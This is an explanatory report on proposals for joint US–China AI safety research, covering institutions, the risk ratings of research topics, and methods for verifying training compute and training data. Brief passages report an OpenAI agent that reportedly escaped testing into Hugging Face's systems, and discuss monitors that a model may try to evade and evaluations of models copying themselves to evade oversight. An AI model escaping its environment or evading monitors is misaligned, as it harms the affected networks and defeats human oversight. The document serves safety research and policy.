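# Proposals for joint US–China technical research on AI safety

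## What joint safety research would be, and who would do it

In joint US–China research on AI safety, researchers from both countries would work together on technical projects to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. People could misuse a system, for instance to attack a power grid, or the system could malfunction, or its operators could lose control of it. Scientists and policy institutes have mainly proposed joint work on testing AI models (the trained programs at the core of products such as ChatGPT), understanding how they work internally, and checking claims that companies and governments make about them.

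So far the two governments have mostly talked. In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. In November they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for the technology, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). As of early December 2026 the governments have announced no jointly funded research programme.

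### Joint research, parallel research and talks

Proposals for "cooperation" can involve very different amounts of work. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) distinguish coordination from collaboration. In coordination, several parties acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals, which each then pursues independently. In collaboration, they pursue the goals jointly. Their example of coordination is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the EU reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses but did not take on any joint work. Their example of collaboration is a joint research and testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Bucknall and colleagues note that scholars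 do not agree on these terms, but the practical difference is whether people from both countries are working on the same project.

Joint research is collaboration on a technical project. The participants share a question and a method, and probably some data or code, and they take joint responsibility for the result.

A dialogue requires much less of them. Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the September agreement as one to "exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits". Diplomats call talks between governments Track I, and unofficial talks between scholars, former officials or company staff Track II. Either kind can help to choose a research topic, and one Track II meeting of Western and Chinese academics singled out methods for checking claims about AI systems. Somebody still has to do the research after the talks.

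An incident alert is narrower still. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese network, Washington could use the new channel to tell Beijing that this was an accident. Neither side would need to know why the agent did it, which is the question joint research would investigate.

Parallel research with exchange is the arrangement most easily confused with joint research. Each country does its own safety work, and the two share chosen methods or results. A laboratory in Beijing and another in California might each test whether their own models help with making poisons, then compare how they scored the answers without sharing the answers themselves. By Bucknall and colleagues' definitions, this is closer to coordination. It exposes little, so cautious proposals tend to amount to this, even if their titles suggest joint research.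 In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests a "joint technical working group" that would meet regularly to exchange experience as models evolve. Although the group would be joint, the two countries could still do all their research separately.

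American and Chinese academics already write AI safety papers together, and China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American authors since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues. But this work lacks a programme with a mandate and funding.

### The technical terms

An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or tends to do, without examining its internal workings. Some evaluations are benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions with a marking scheme. In others, testers try to make the model misbehave, or run experiments to see what people can do with its help. A recent benchmark is DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with the American government's testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem has 600 chemistry questions, and Scale tested roughly 30 leading models on it. The models generally answered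 about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. Scale sensibly keeps the questions private because models learn the answers to tests that circulate widely, and the same concern means that sharing a test with a foreign partner takes some thought.

A model can score low because it is weak, or because the tester did not know how to get good work out of it. *Elicitation* is the set of techniques for getting the best possible performance out of a model during a test.

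*Dual-use* means usable for good and for harm. Madhu Sehwag, who led the DualChem research at Scale, gave FedScoop the example of a question about synthesising a protein, because the same process can yield a good material or a bad one. In the debate about US–China research, the two uses are usually improving safety and gaining a military or competitive advantage. For example, a developer can test how well a model finds flaws in software to learn what to guard against, and an army can use the same test to judge how useful the model would be.

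*Interpretability* researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that an item is in stock when it has sold out. The wrong answer alone does not show whether the model lacked the information or had it and answered falsely anyway. A researcher who could read the internal computations might be able to tell, which matters because the two faults need different repairs.

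*Verification* means technical procedures that let one party check another's claim about an AI system or its hardware. An electricity meter similarly lets a supplier check how much power a household used without learning what it was for. The AI counterpart might be a way to confirm how much computing a company used to train a model. Verification starts from a claim, whereas evaluation looks for new information. Working out what data a model learned from would be evaluation. If a developer states that it trained the model on a particular dataset, confirming or refuting that statement is verification, and in principle the checker can do it while learning little else.

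*Capability spillover* is an improvement in what AI systems can do that arises as a side effect of safety research. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. The method makes models safer and also improves their performance.

### Who would take part in the United States

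The obvious official partner is a small centre inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name that many documents still use. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so "SI" in current White House documents simply means AI. The Chinese government has not adopted the term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes official texts in which Washington announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls the same talks an "AI Dialogue".

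CAISSI does the right kind of work for a joint programme. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. But the list also includes assessing "adversary" systems, looking for backdoors (hidden ways in) and foreign influence in them, and helping ensure US dominance of international standards. A March presentation by NIST (2026) put tracking the AI competition with China among its focus areas. The centre has already assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and a Chinese laboratory would have to be persuaded that an office that inspects Chinese models could also be a research partner.

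It is also struggling. The Associated Press reported in November (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, ABC News, 2026) that the centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader. It has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money. For joint research, the lack of publication looks like the bigger problem, since a partner that does not publish its own findings would find it hard to publish shared ones.

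The most capable American models belong to companies, so a joint programme would need the companies' consent to study them. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX attended a White House meeting in September on a voluntary safety pact, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Several developers already let the government test their systems. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release. Universities are the other likely hosts for joint projects. Researchers at Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, are among Bucknall's co-authors. Academics can start a paper with a colleague abroad without a summit, though they must observe export controls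 and their governments' security guidance.

### Who would take part in China

China's counterpart to the safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 around an AI summit in Paris. Its Chinese name describes it as a research network, which is more accurate. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main job was to represent China abroad and that it did not itself test models. Its leaders said it had the government's support, which the paper judged credible, but the exact relationship was unclear. An agreement with CnAISDA might therefore commit the Chinese state, or it might commit only the well-connected professors involved.

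In July 2026, CnAISDA ran a closed workshop in Shanghai on testing, standards and cooperation, with more than 70 participants, including members of an American delegation. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, reports that CnAISDA promised to advance research on safety evaluation, which is more than Singer and colleagues saw it doing a year earlier. But the technical work presented came from its members, so a joint project would probably have to be with one of them.

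Tsinghua University is the centre of the network. CnAISDA lists its address and telephone number there, and two of its best-known figures work there: the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to China's State Council. Yao's team builds safety benchmarks and automated tests. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute and founding member, also tests models, and one of its researchers presented a scheme at the July workshop for grading how mature an AI system's safety is. Singer and colleagues say that tests by CnAISDA's members range from checks for content that the government thinks harms China's image to checks for advice on making dangerous chemicals. The second kind resembles the work of Western institutes. They add that the quality of the Chinese tests is sometimes unclear, and joint testing would be one way for outsiders to find out.

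Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, has no models of its own to protect. Its English-language newsletter is one of the main ways for foreigners to follow the Chinese debate. Concordia AI (2025) reported there that 17 Chinese companies had endorsed a set of safety commitments.

The most important Chinese companies for this research are DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Several of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model and run it on their own machines. An American researcher can therefore study the internals of GLM-5.2 without asking anyone in China. Chinese researchers cannot do the same with the strongest American models, because their developers keep the weights private. The two sides would therefore start any project that involves looking inside models with unequal access.

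### The argument for joint work, and the worry

One argument for joint research is that some AI failures and some misuse cross borders. A criminal can use a model from one country against a hospital in another, and Xiao warns that a government might mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack and retaliate. She also cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open model from Z.ai helped to contain it. This is good evidence that the risks cross borders, but weaker evidence for joint research, because anyone can download an open model and using it required no agreement from Beijing. The better argument is that both countries are more likely to trust research they do together. If CAISSI alone declares a Chinese model dangerous, the model's maker can cite the centre's mandate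 as a reason to dismiss the finding. A test that people from both countries designed and ran is harder to dismiss. At the Shanghai workshop, Yao similarly said that trust comes from open methods, shared standards and tests that others can reproduce. Bucknall and colleagues expect that each side is more likely to use a verification tool it helped to build.

The worry is that joint work would help a rival. A safety technique might make everyone's models more capable, or the side that is behind might learn more from the contact than the side that is ahead. Bucknall and colleagues also list leaked secrets and sabotage as risks. Americans voice this fear most often, but the Chinese have a version of it too. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, whom Concordia AI's newsletter quotes in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, wants reciprocal exchange on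 testing methods and says that China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". The danger depends heavily on the topic. A method for confirming how much computing a training run used probably teaches neither side to build a better model. A joint test of whether a model can help to make a nuclear or biological weapon is riskier, because the people who write the questions may have to reveal some of what their own governments know about such weapons.

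## Which research topics two rivals could share

University guidance may ask a researcher who wants to work with a colleague in a rival country to look for military links, compare names against sanctions lists and consult the American list of goods under export control. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these checks deal with the technology itself. Their paper, from spring 2025, is the fullest attempt to examine the technology in the case of AI safety. Its 22 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford. They rate four areas of research against four risks, and judge that rivals would find it easier to share work on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluation.

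### The four risks

Safety research could make AI more capable everywhere, either because the findings also improve capabilities or because they make a system dependable enough for uses that its owner would not have risked before. A state that wanted to keep those gains for itself would prefer not to share the research. Bucknall and colleagues add that if the resulting capability is dangerous enough, a state might have reason not to do the research at all.

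Joint work could also help the rival in particular. A leading country might accept general progress but would object to anything that narrows its lead. The rival could apply the results or learn from the knowledge and equipment it received to take part.

Joint research could also expose secrets about things other than AI. To estimate how much damage an AI-enabled cyberattack could do to a country's digital networks, researchers need to know those networks well, and a joint study would give that knowledge to the other side.

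Finally, a partner could use the project to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software or by misusing shared computers.

Bucknall and colleagues drew these risks from game-theoretic work on how states cooperate and compete, and they do not claim the list is complete. They rate each area as follows.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
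|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: it checks claims about a system and does not improve the system | Minimal: the parties can limit checks to properties they all know about | Minimal to moderate: work on chip-based checks may reveal details of hardware | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a backdoor and fake compliance |
| Protocols | Minimal: they write down existing knowledge | Minimal: the parties can keep to what they both know | Minimal: the parties can leave out national security topics | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though states sometimes bend standards to their own interests |
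| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools can speed up other AI work | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use the tools for its own models, though partners might notice | Moderate: building on national systems may reveal how they work | Moderate: a partner could misuse computers or plant backdoors |
| Evaluation | Minimal to moderate: tests may spread ways of getting more out of a model | Minimal to moderate: the rival may learn those techniques | Moderate: weapons and cyber tests draw on specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: sharing questions gives little opening, but access to a model gives more |

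No cell in the table is rated above "moderate", so the gap between the easy areas and the hard ones is fairly small. Bucknall and colleagues say rivals need not avoid cooperating on infrastructure and evaluation. Within evaluation, they see much less danger in testing whether models produce false or biased content than in testing whether models can help with a cyberattack. They also think foreign partners would be especially useful for tests in several languages.

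### Protocols and best practices

A protocol is a written procedure that companies or governments agree to follow, or an outcome they agree to reach. Much of the work on protocols would be what Bucknall and colleagues call coordination, because each country could apply the protocol at home. Research is still needed wherever nobody yet knows what the protocol should require. The paper suggests four subjects.

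One topic the two countries could share is safety frameworks, in which a developer sets out how it will look for dangerous abilities in its models, how much risk it will accept, and what it will do if a model exceeds that level. Companies in both countries have made such commitments. Governments could work out together how to judge the frameworks, and researchers could help set the risk thresholds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) says that companies and governments may find it in their own interest to share risk thresholds even with competitors. It came out of a meeting in May 2026, and its contributors include staff of Alibaba, Huawei, OpenAI and Anthropic.

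The two countries could also develop a shared protocol for reporting AI incidents. Public databases of incidents rely on news articles, so they miss whatever companies keep to themselves. If both countries used the same definition of an incident, each could run its own reporting system and the figures would still be comparable. The protocol would also have to settle which incidents are serious enough to report, what a report should contain and who should receive it. It would be useful immediately, because Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel in September 2026. Without a common definition, each side would have to guess which incidents the other wanted to hear about. Agreeing on terms is at least possible. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes an AI glossary produced through a dialogue between the Brookings Institution,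 a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University.

Standards for securing model weights are a harder topic for rivals to share. A thief who copies the weights has the model, so companies have to keep their own defences secret. Bucknall and colleagues think the two sides could still jointly develop cryptographic methods for protecting weights, ways for an outsider to check a company's security without seeing the weights, and specifications for connecting tamper-resistant hardware. They cite as a precedent the international standards for cryptographic equipment, which countries wrote together while each kept its own secure version.

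Weight security probably deserves a worse rating than the "minimal" it gets as part of protocols. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, warn that detailed information about how developers secure weights could help people get round those defences. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked a national strategy for deterring state theft or sabotage of AI assets first. An American official would probably see China as the likely thief. The two countries might still be able to work on a general standard, such as a rule that companies must keep weights encrypted even while the model runs. A thief would learn very little from that rule, but could learn a lot from a description of how one company follows it.

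Finally, rivals could jointly review existing research. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which appeared in May 2024. Reviews cost little and use published work. Their main weakness is that governments may pressure the writers.

Protocols in general are subject to political pressure. Bucknall and colleagues report that Chinese actors have pushed standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and that China then used trade rules to impose them on foreign companies. They consider this an exception and say the most influential standards bodies still work well. But the American government's testing centre also has a mandate to help ensure US dominance of international standards. Both sides would therefore have a motive to word a shared protocol in their own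 favour, which seems a likelier form of sabotage than hiding a backdoor in it.

### Shared infrastructure

Infrastructure means the equipment and software that researchers use to study AI systems. The least risky kind is software for running tests. Britain's safety institute built one such package, Inspect, and a Singaporean foundation built another, Project Moonshot. A network of government safety institutes, which does not include China, used both in a trial exercise. If laboratories in two countries ran their tests on the same software, they could more easily tell whether a difference in scores came from the models or from the set-up. Bucknall and colleagues expect that the two sides could build such software without sharing their elicitation techniques. The risk of building it together looks closer to that of a protocol than to the "moderate" ratings for infrastructure as a whole.

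A shared computing cluster is much more ambitious. Some safety experiments need a lot of computing power because the models are so large, and governments have begun to fund public clusters for academics. A joint cluster would let American and Chinese researchers run the same experiment on the same machines and test verification tools, such as methods for confirming what a computer has been running.

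Bucknall and colleagues compare the idea to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and to the International Space Station. But they note in a footnote that ITER, an international fusion project that includes rival powers, is nine years behind schedule and that private companies may overtake it. AI chips go out of date within a few years, so a cluster that came nine years late would be close to useless.

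The paper's remaining suggestion is to test the systems that supervise AI. Companies use monitors to watch a model and step in when it misbehaves, but researchers have only begun to measure how well these monitors handle cyberattacks, biological threats or a model that tries to evade them. Bucknall and colleagues think that testing monitors avoids the risks of testing the models directly. It does seem to avoid the risk of helping a rival advance its AI. But a list of the attacks a monitor misses could also help someone defeat it, so the partners would do better to test monitors that neither country relies on.

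### An incident definition against a shared cluster

Suppose American and Chinese researchers are considering two proposals. One is to write a common definition of an AI incident, which would cover cases where an agent leaves the environment its operators set for it. The other is to build a cluster of several thousand advanced chips in a third country.

Defining what counts as an accident would not help anyone train a more capable model. The cluster might, because researchers can train stronger models on the same chips they use for safety experiments. Bucknall and colleagues expect the effect to be small, since the world already has so much AI infrastructure.

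The two proposals differ most in what the rival could gain. A definition gives neither side an advantage, but the cluster would give China useful computing power while American export controls restrict its access to the best chips. Bucknall and colleagues reply that misuse is easier to spot on a shared machine than on a private one. That is fair if the partners keep good logs, but their rating of "minimal to moderate" looks low for this pair of countries. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) note that members of Congress already want tough new limits on who can use American technology in data centres abroad.

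A shared definition of an AI incident would not reveal sensitive information, but the reports based on it might. For example, a report that an agent shut down part of a power grid would show where the grid is weak. To limit this risk, the two sides could agree on a short form that gives the type and severity of an incident but omits its technical cause. If they shared a computing cluster, engineers from each side would learn something about how the other secures its machines, which would be hard to avoid while running the cluster together.

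A government could do deliberate harm by arguing for a narrow definition that left out its own accidents, but the other side would see the wording and could object. A backdoor in the cluster's software might go unnoticed for years. For verification tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers publish the code and pay outsiders to find flaws. The same approach would help with the cluster, but outsiders cannot inspect its hardware as easily.

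The definition is the safer option on all four risks, but it achieves less. It would help the two governments understand each other when something goes wrong, while a cluster could produce new knowledge about how to prevent it.

### Two other ways of choosing topics

Guest and Williams wrote their list for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, in May 2024. They chose topics for unofficial talks, so the list covers what researchers could safely discuss, and joint research would usually expose more. They assessed each topic for two risks. The first is proliferation, the spread of information on how to build AI with offensive or dual-use abilities, which roughly matches the risk of advancing the rival. The second is unintended capabilities disclosure, in which a participant reveals how strong a country's AI already is.

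Disclosure is an easily overlooked risk, and Bucknall and colleagues give it no separate heading. If a company mentions that it has started testing its models for a particular danger, listeners may conclude that the models are close to posing it. A sudden tightening of security suggests the same. A rival could learn this without hearing any technical details, and might then invest in countermeasures or act more boldly because it was less uncertain about what it faced.

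Most of the topics that pass both tests concern governance. They include lessons from assessing risks before release, outside audits, national regulation, "red lines" that no developer should cross, and ways of keeping dangerous AI from third countries. Guest and Williams also name three technical subjects that should do little to make AI more useful:

- *Multi-agent safety* concerns how AI systems behave when they meet one another. Even simple trading programs contributed to the "flash crash" in financial markets in 2010. One country may be unable to fix such failures alone, because the systems can have many different owners.
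- *Power aversion* means keeping a system from acquiring money or influence that its task does not call for. It may make the system less capable.
- *Anomaly detection* means noticing when a system behaves oddly, for instance because it has received an input unlike anything in its training.

Guest and Williams are more specific about evaluation than Bucknall and colleagues. They propose sharing methods for testing whether a model can evade human oversight, for example by copying itself to another server, but not methods for testing whether it can help build a weapon. Testers often have to push a model towards the ability they want to measure, and no government wants to show a rival how to do that for bioweapons. Guest and Williams found it harder to imagine a rival turning evasion into a weapon, although they admitted that such tests could help anyone building better agents. The distinction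 has become less clear since 2024, because an agent that can escape a test and get into another company's systems, as an OpenAI agent reportedly did, has skills an attacker would want.

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, that they collected in April 2024. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance approach each described, then rated the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak. In both countries' documents, they found concern about systems that are unreliable or hard to understand, and support for involving many kinds of organisation in governance and using AI to improve safety.

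This method has the advantage of using both Chinese and American texts, but two governments can use the same word differently. Guest and Williams give the example of misuse. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold core socialist values, and few Americans would call it misuse to produce text that does not. The sorting also relied on judgement, and Siddiqui and colleagues did not formally measure whether different readers would sort the passages the same way. The American documents included President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded, so some of the overlap they found may no longer exist.

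All three lists focus on shared practices for making AI reliable and managing its risks, and steer away from joint work on weapons. Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, an earlier version of Siddiqui and colleagues' study, excluded topics that were too sensitive or tied to existing tensions. Only Bucknall and colleagues make verification central, although Guest and Williams's list includes outside audits, which come close to it. Only Guest and Williams recommend specific methods for making models safer.

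The lists are not independent, which weakens their agreement as evidence. Saad Siddiqui was joint first author of Bucknall's paper and also led the study of documents. Guest and Williams thank him for his help, and Bucknall and colleagues cite Guest and Williams.

### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings are expert judgements. Bucknall and colleagues give a reason for each one but did not survey officials or check the ratings against past projects. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution. A panel in Beijing might have worried more about verification, for example, since American inspectors in a Chinese data centre could learn what chips China has managed to obtain.

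The areas are also too broad to guide a funder. Weight security is in the area rated safest, and software for testing models is in one of those rated riskiest, yet the software is probably safer to share. It would make more sense to rate each project separately, taking into account what the partners would share during the work.

More importantly, the ratings leave out benefits. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge this, and Guest and Williams likewise do not try to decide how much risk a topic is worth. Choosing topics by risk alone favours work that is harmless because it is unimportant. People who start from the dangers of AI choose different topics. MacCarthy and Schonander propose that the two governments exchange testing methods for cyberattacks, for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and for reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Xiao calls misuse by non-state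 actors the most promising area for early cooperation, starting with cyber and biological risks. She expects subjects such as protecting children and AI's effect on jobs to cause the least political trouble. But Bucknall and colleagues see the greatest danger of exposing secrets in cyber and biological tests.

The two approaches can be combined, though not neatly. A funder could start with a serious danger and then look for the part of the work that reveals the least sensitive information. For biological weapons, the two countries might agree on how to run and report a test while each writes its own questions. How much to share depends on trust among allies too. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025) sorts information into "No Brainers", a "Gray Area" and a "High Trust" tier for partners with strong relationships. The US and China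 would have to start with the "No Brainers".

The paper also predates the models of 2026, so some of its risk ratings are probably too low. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the company left Chinese institutions out of the group that used Mythos to fix such flaws, and refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. A "moderate" rating seems too low for joint tests of a model like that, because they could reveal flaws in software that both countries run, and either government might prefer to exploit them. Protocols have also become somewhat riskier, because the newest safety practices concern models that the other side has never seen, and writing them down would disclose more than common knowledge.

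It is less clear whether the risk of helping the rival has risen or fallen. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, including many of the leading Chinese ones, are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. China may therefore have less to learn from a joint project than it did in 2025, but when the gap is a few months, even a small gain could close much of it.

Open-weight models have also made it more pressing to research how to make them safe after release, a topic Bucknall and colleagues did not rate separately. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander call this an unsolved technical problem that would benefit from collaboration, and Bengio and colleagues describe managing misuse of open models as a shared international interest. One method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Research on this should carry little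 risk of advancing AI capabilities, since it aims to leave the model knowing less. But the partners would have to be careful with the filter itself, because a weapon-maker would learn what to look for from a detailed list of what to remove.

Nobody appears to have redone the ratings since. The closest thing to a revision is a list of areas of mutual interest in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which cites Bucknall and colleagues and includes certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. The 2026 edition repeats the list. Neither edition explains why it adds evaluation to the two areas rated easier in the original paper. The 2026 edition also includes shared incident reporting and secure facilities for outside testing among the needs common to every kind of risk. Bucknall contributed to that edition, and its steering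 committee included Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, so the list now has some Chinese support that the original ratings lacked. But the contributors agreed only on research priorities, and the document does not commit either government to fund them.

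## Joint research on verifying claims about AI systems

Verification has the most direct use between governments of any topic that two rivals could research together. If the United States and China agreed to limit how they train AI, each would fear that the other was cheating, and a country that complied alone could fall behind. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that states may therefore refuse limits they cannot check.

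Bucknall and colleagues think verification is a suitable topic for rivals partly because the two sides can limit what a check reveals. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Partners in AI verification could likewise agree in advance what to measure and how precisely. Checking a claim also rarely improves the model. The main exception is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, because the work may reveal properties that the developers did not know about. Such methods do not yet work on language models, so this is a minor concern for now.

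Each side would distrust a verification tool that the other had built alone, so there is reason to build the tools together. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) of Tsinghua University writes that Beijing cannot separate American companies' safety tests from those companies' interests, while Washington is little reassured by a pledge that no outsider can check. Dong wants the two sides to start on jointly designed verification now, without waiting for political trust. Joint design would also help make the tools work in Chinese data centres, which use both American and Chinese chips. A tool that worked with only one kind would leave the rest unchecked.

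Baker and colleagues divide the problem into declared and undeclared computing. For declared computing, a verifier checks whether the developer produced its models in the way it says and whether the test results it reports are accurate. For undeclared computing, the verifier checks whether a known data centre is doing undisclosed work and whether there are undisclosed data centres. Most of the research that American and Chinese scientists could do together concerns declared computing and undisclosed work at known data centres. Finding undisclosed data centres is largely a job for intelligence agencies.

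### Accounting for the computing used in training

A developer would declare how many chips it used, each chip's top speed, how long the chips ran and their utilisation, which is the share of top speed that goes into useful training. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data from memory or from one another. Multiplying the four figures gives the number of operations, or individual calculations, in the training run.

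A cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% utilisation, performs 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second. Over 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), that comes to about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The same cluster would need about 289 days to reach 10²⁶.

Suppose the two countries have agreed on a limit of 10²⁶ operations, and a developer declares a 250-day run on this cluster. If the declaration is true, the run stays under the limit, but a developer could hide a breach with a fairly small lie.

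| What the developer misstates | What is true | Operations in 250 days | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 chips at 40% on one site | 8.6 × 10²⁵ | |
| Number of chips | 12,000 chips | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | A count on site, or electricity use about a fifth higher than expected |
| Utilisation | 50% | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | Detailed power readings, together with a re-run of part of the work |
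| Number of sites | 5,000 more chips elsewhere | 1.30 × 10²⁶ | Chip sales records, satellite images, whistleblowers or intelligence |

The chip count is the easiest of these to check, since chips are physical objects and use a lot of electricity. Utilisation is harder to check because engineers could raise it from 40% to 50% by improving their software, without adding chips, and electricity use does not rise in proportion to useful work. A chip can also use power on calculations that it repeats or discards. Baker and colleagues say it is an open research problem to estimate the best utilisation that engineers could achieve for a given training job and cluster, and the pattern of power use that would go with it. The two countries would also have to agree on how to count operations, because many chips run much faster when they use less precise numbers.

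Instruments at a declared site would not reveal a second, undeclared site. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over several data centres with little loss of efficiency. The second site might also be in another country. According to a 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, the White House says the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, accessed through a cloud service. An agreement that covered only data centres in the United States and China would miss a case like that.

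A developer could also declare the right chips but lie about their use, for example by saying that a cluster is answering customers' questions when it is training a new model. Training and answering questions tend to draw power in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites measurements from Nvidia H200 chips that include training hidden inside work declared as serving users. These data suit the problem because a cheating developer would try to make training look like ordinary use.

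This method lets the developer keep its model, data and code private, but it reveals the size and performance of the developer's cluster, both of which a company might reasonably regard as secrets. Power-based checks are still at the research stage, and Baker and colleagues say these checks pose unsolved technical problems.

Even a perfect count would become less useful over time. IFP estimates that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold each year. If so, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train this year might take 10²⁵ next year, which the cluster in the example could perform in 29 days. The countries would have to keep lowering the limit. Baker and colleagues argue more generally that confirming compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule addresses the danger.

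### Confirming what a developer trained on

A developer might declare that it trained a model on a particular dataset with a particular program. So that others can check this claim, it saves copies of the model at intervals during training and computes a hash of each copy and each batch of data. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer hands over the hashes, which reveal practically nothing about the contents but prevent it from changing the record later without being detected.

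The checker then picks some stretches of the training run at random. For each one, a computer that both sides trust loads the saved copy of the model from the start of that stretch and repeats the training on the recorded data. If the result matches the next saved copy, the developer probably trained the model as it claimed. Researchers call one version of this method proof-of-learning.

Repeating a calculation rarely gives exactly the same result, because different hardware and software round numbers slightly differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore combines two checks. The hashes must match exactly, which shows that nobody has tampered with the record. The repeated result only has to be close to the recorded one. The checker divides the size of the difference by the size of the recorded result and accepts anything below a set threshold. *OVIG* (2026) describes a similar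 approach that compares gradients, which the training program uses to adjust the model, and sets the tolerance by experiment.

Random checks can detect a falsified training record with little computation. If a developer has falsified 1% of its record and a checker repeats 300 randomly chosen blocks of training, the chance of hitting at least one false block is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the 90-day run in the earlier example consisted of 100,000 equal blocks, those 300 would be 0.3% of the work, and 100 chips of the same kind could repeat them in 27 days. Baker and colleagues therefore want small trusted clusters, which both sides would help secure, to run these checks.

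That calculation assumes that a false block always fails the check. A capable cheater would try to design data and code that pass, and the tolerance for rounding errors makes this easier. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an open problem. It would suit a joint project because one team could create fakes while the other tried to detect them, and neither would need a frontier model.

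Proving that a developer did not use certain data is harder than proving that it did. IFP gives the example of companies confirming that none of them trains its leading models on research into making viruses more dangerous. A checker can look for evidence that a model learned from a particular dataset, but showing that it never did requires accounting for the whole of its training and making sure that each recorded stretch begins where the last one ended. Harack and colleagues list proving a negative among the main difficulties of AI verification.

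Lighter methods include marking a dataset so that it leaves a recognisable trace in any model trained on it. According to *OVIG*, these methods help to show whether a developer used particular data, but do not establish that the developer followed its declared training process.

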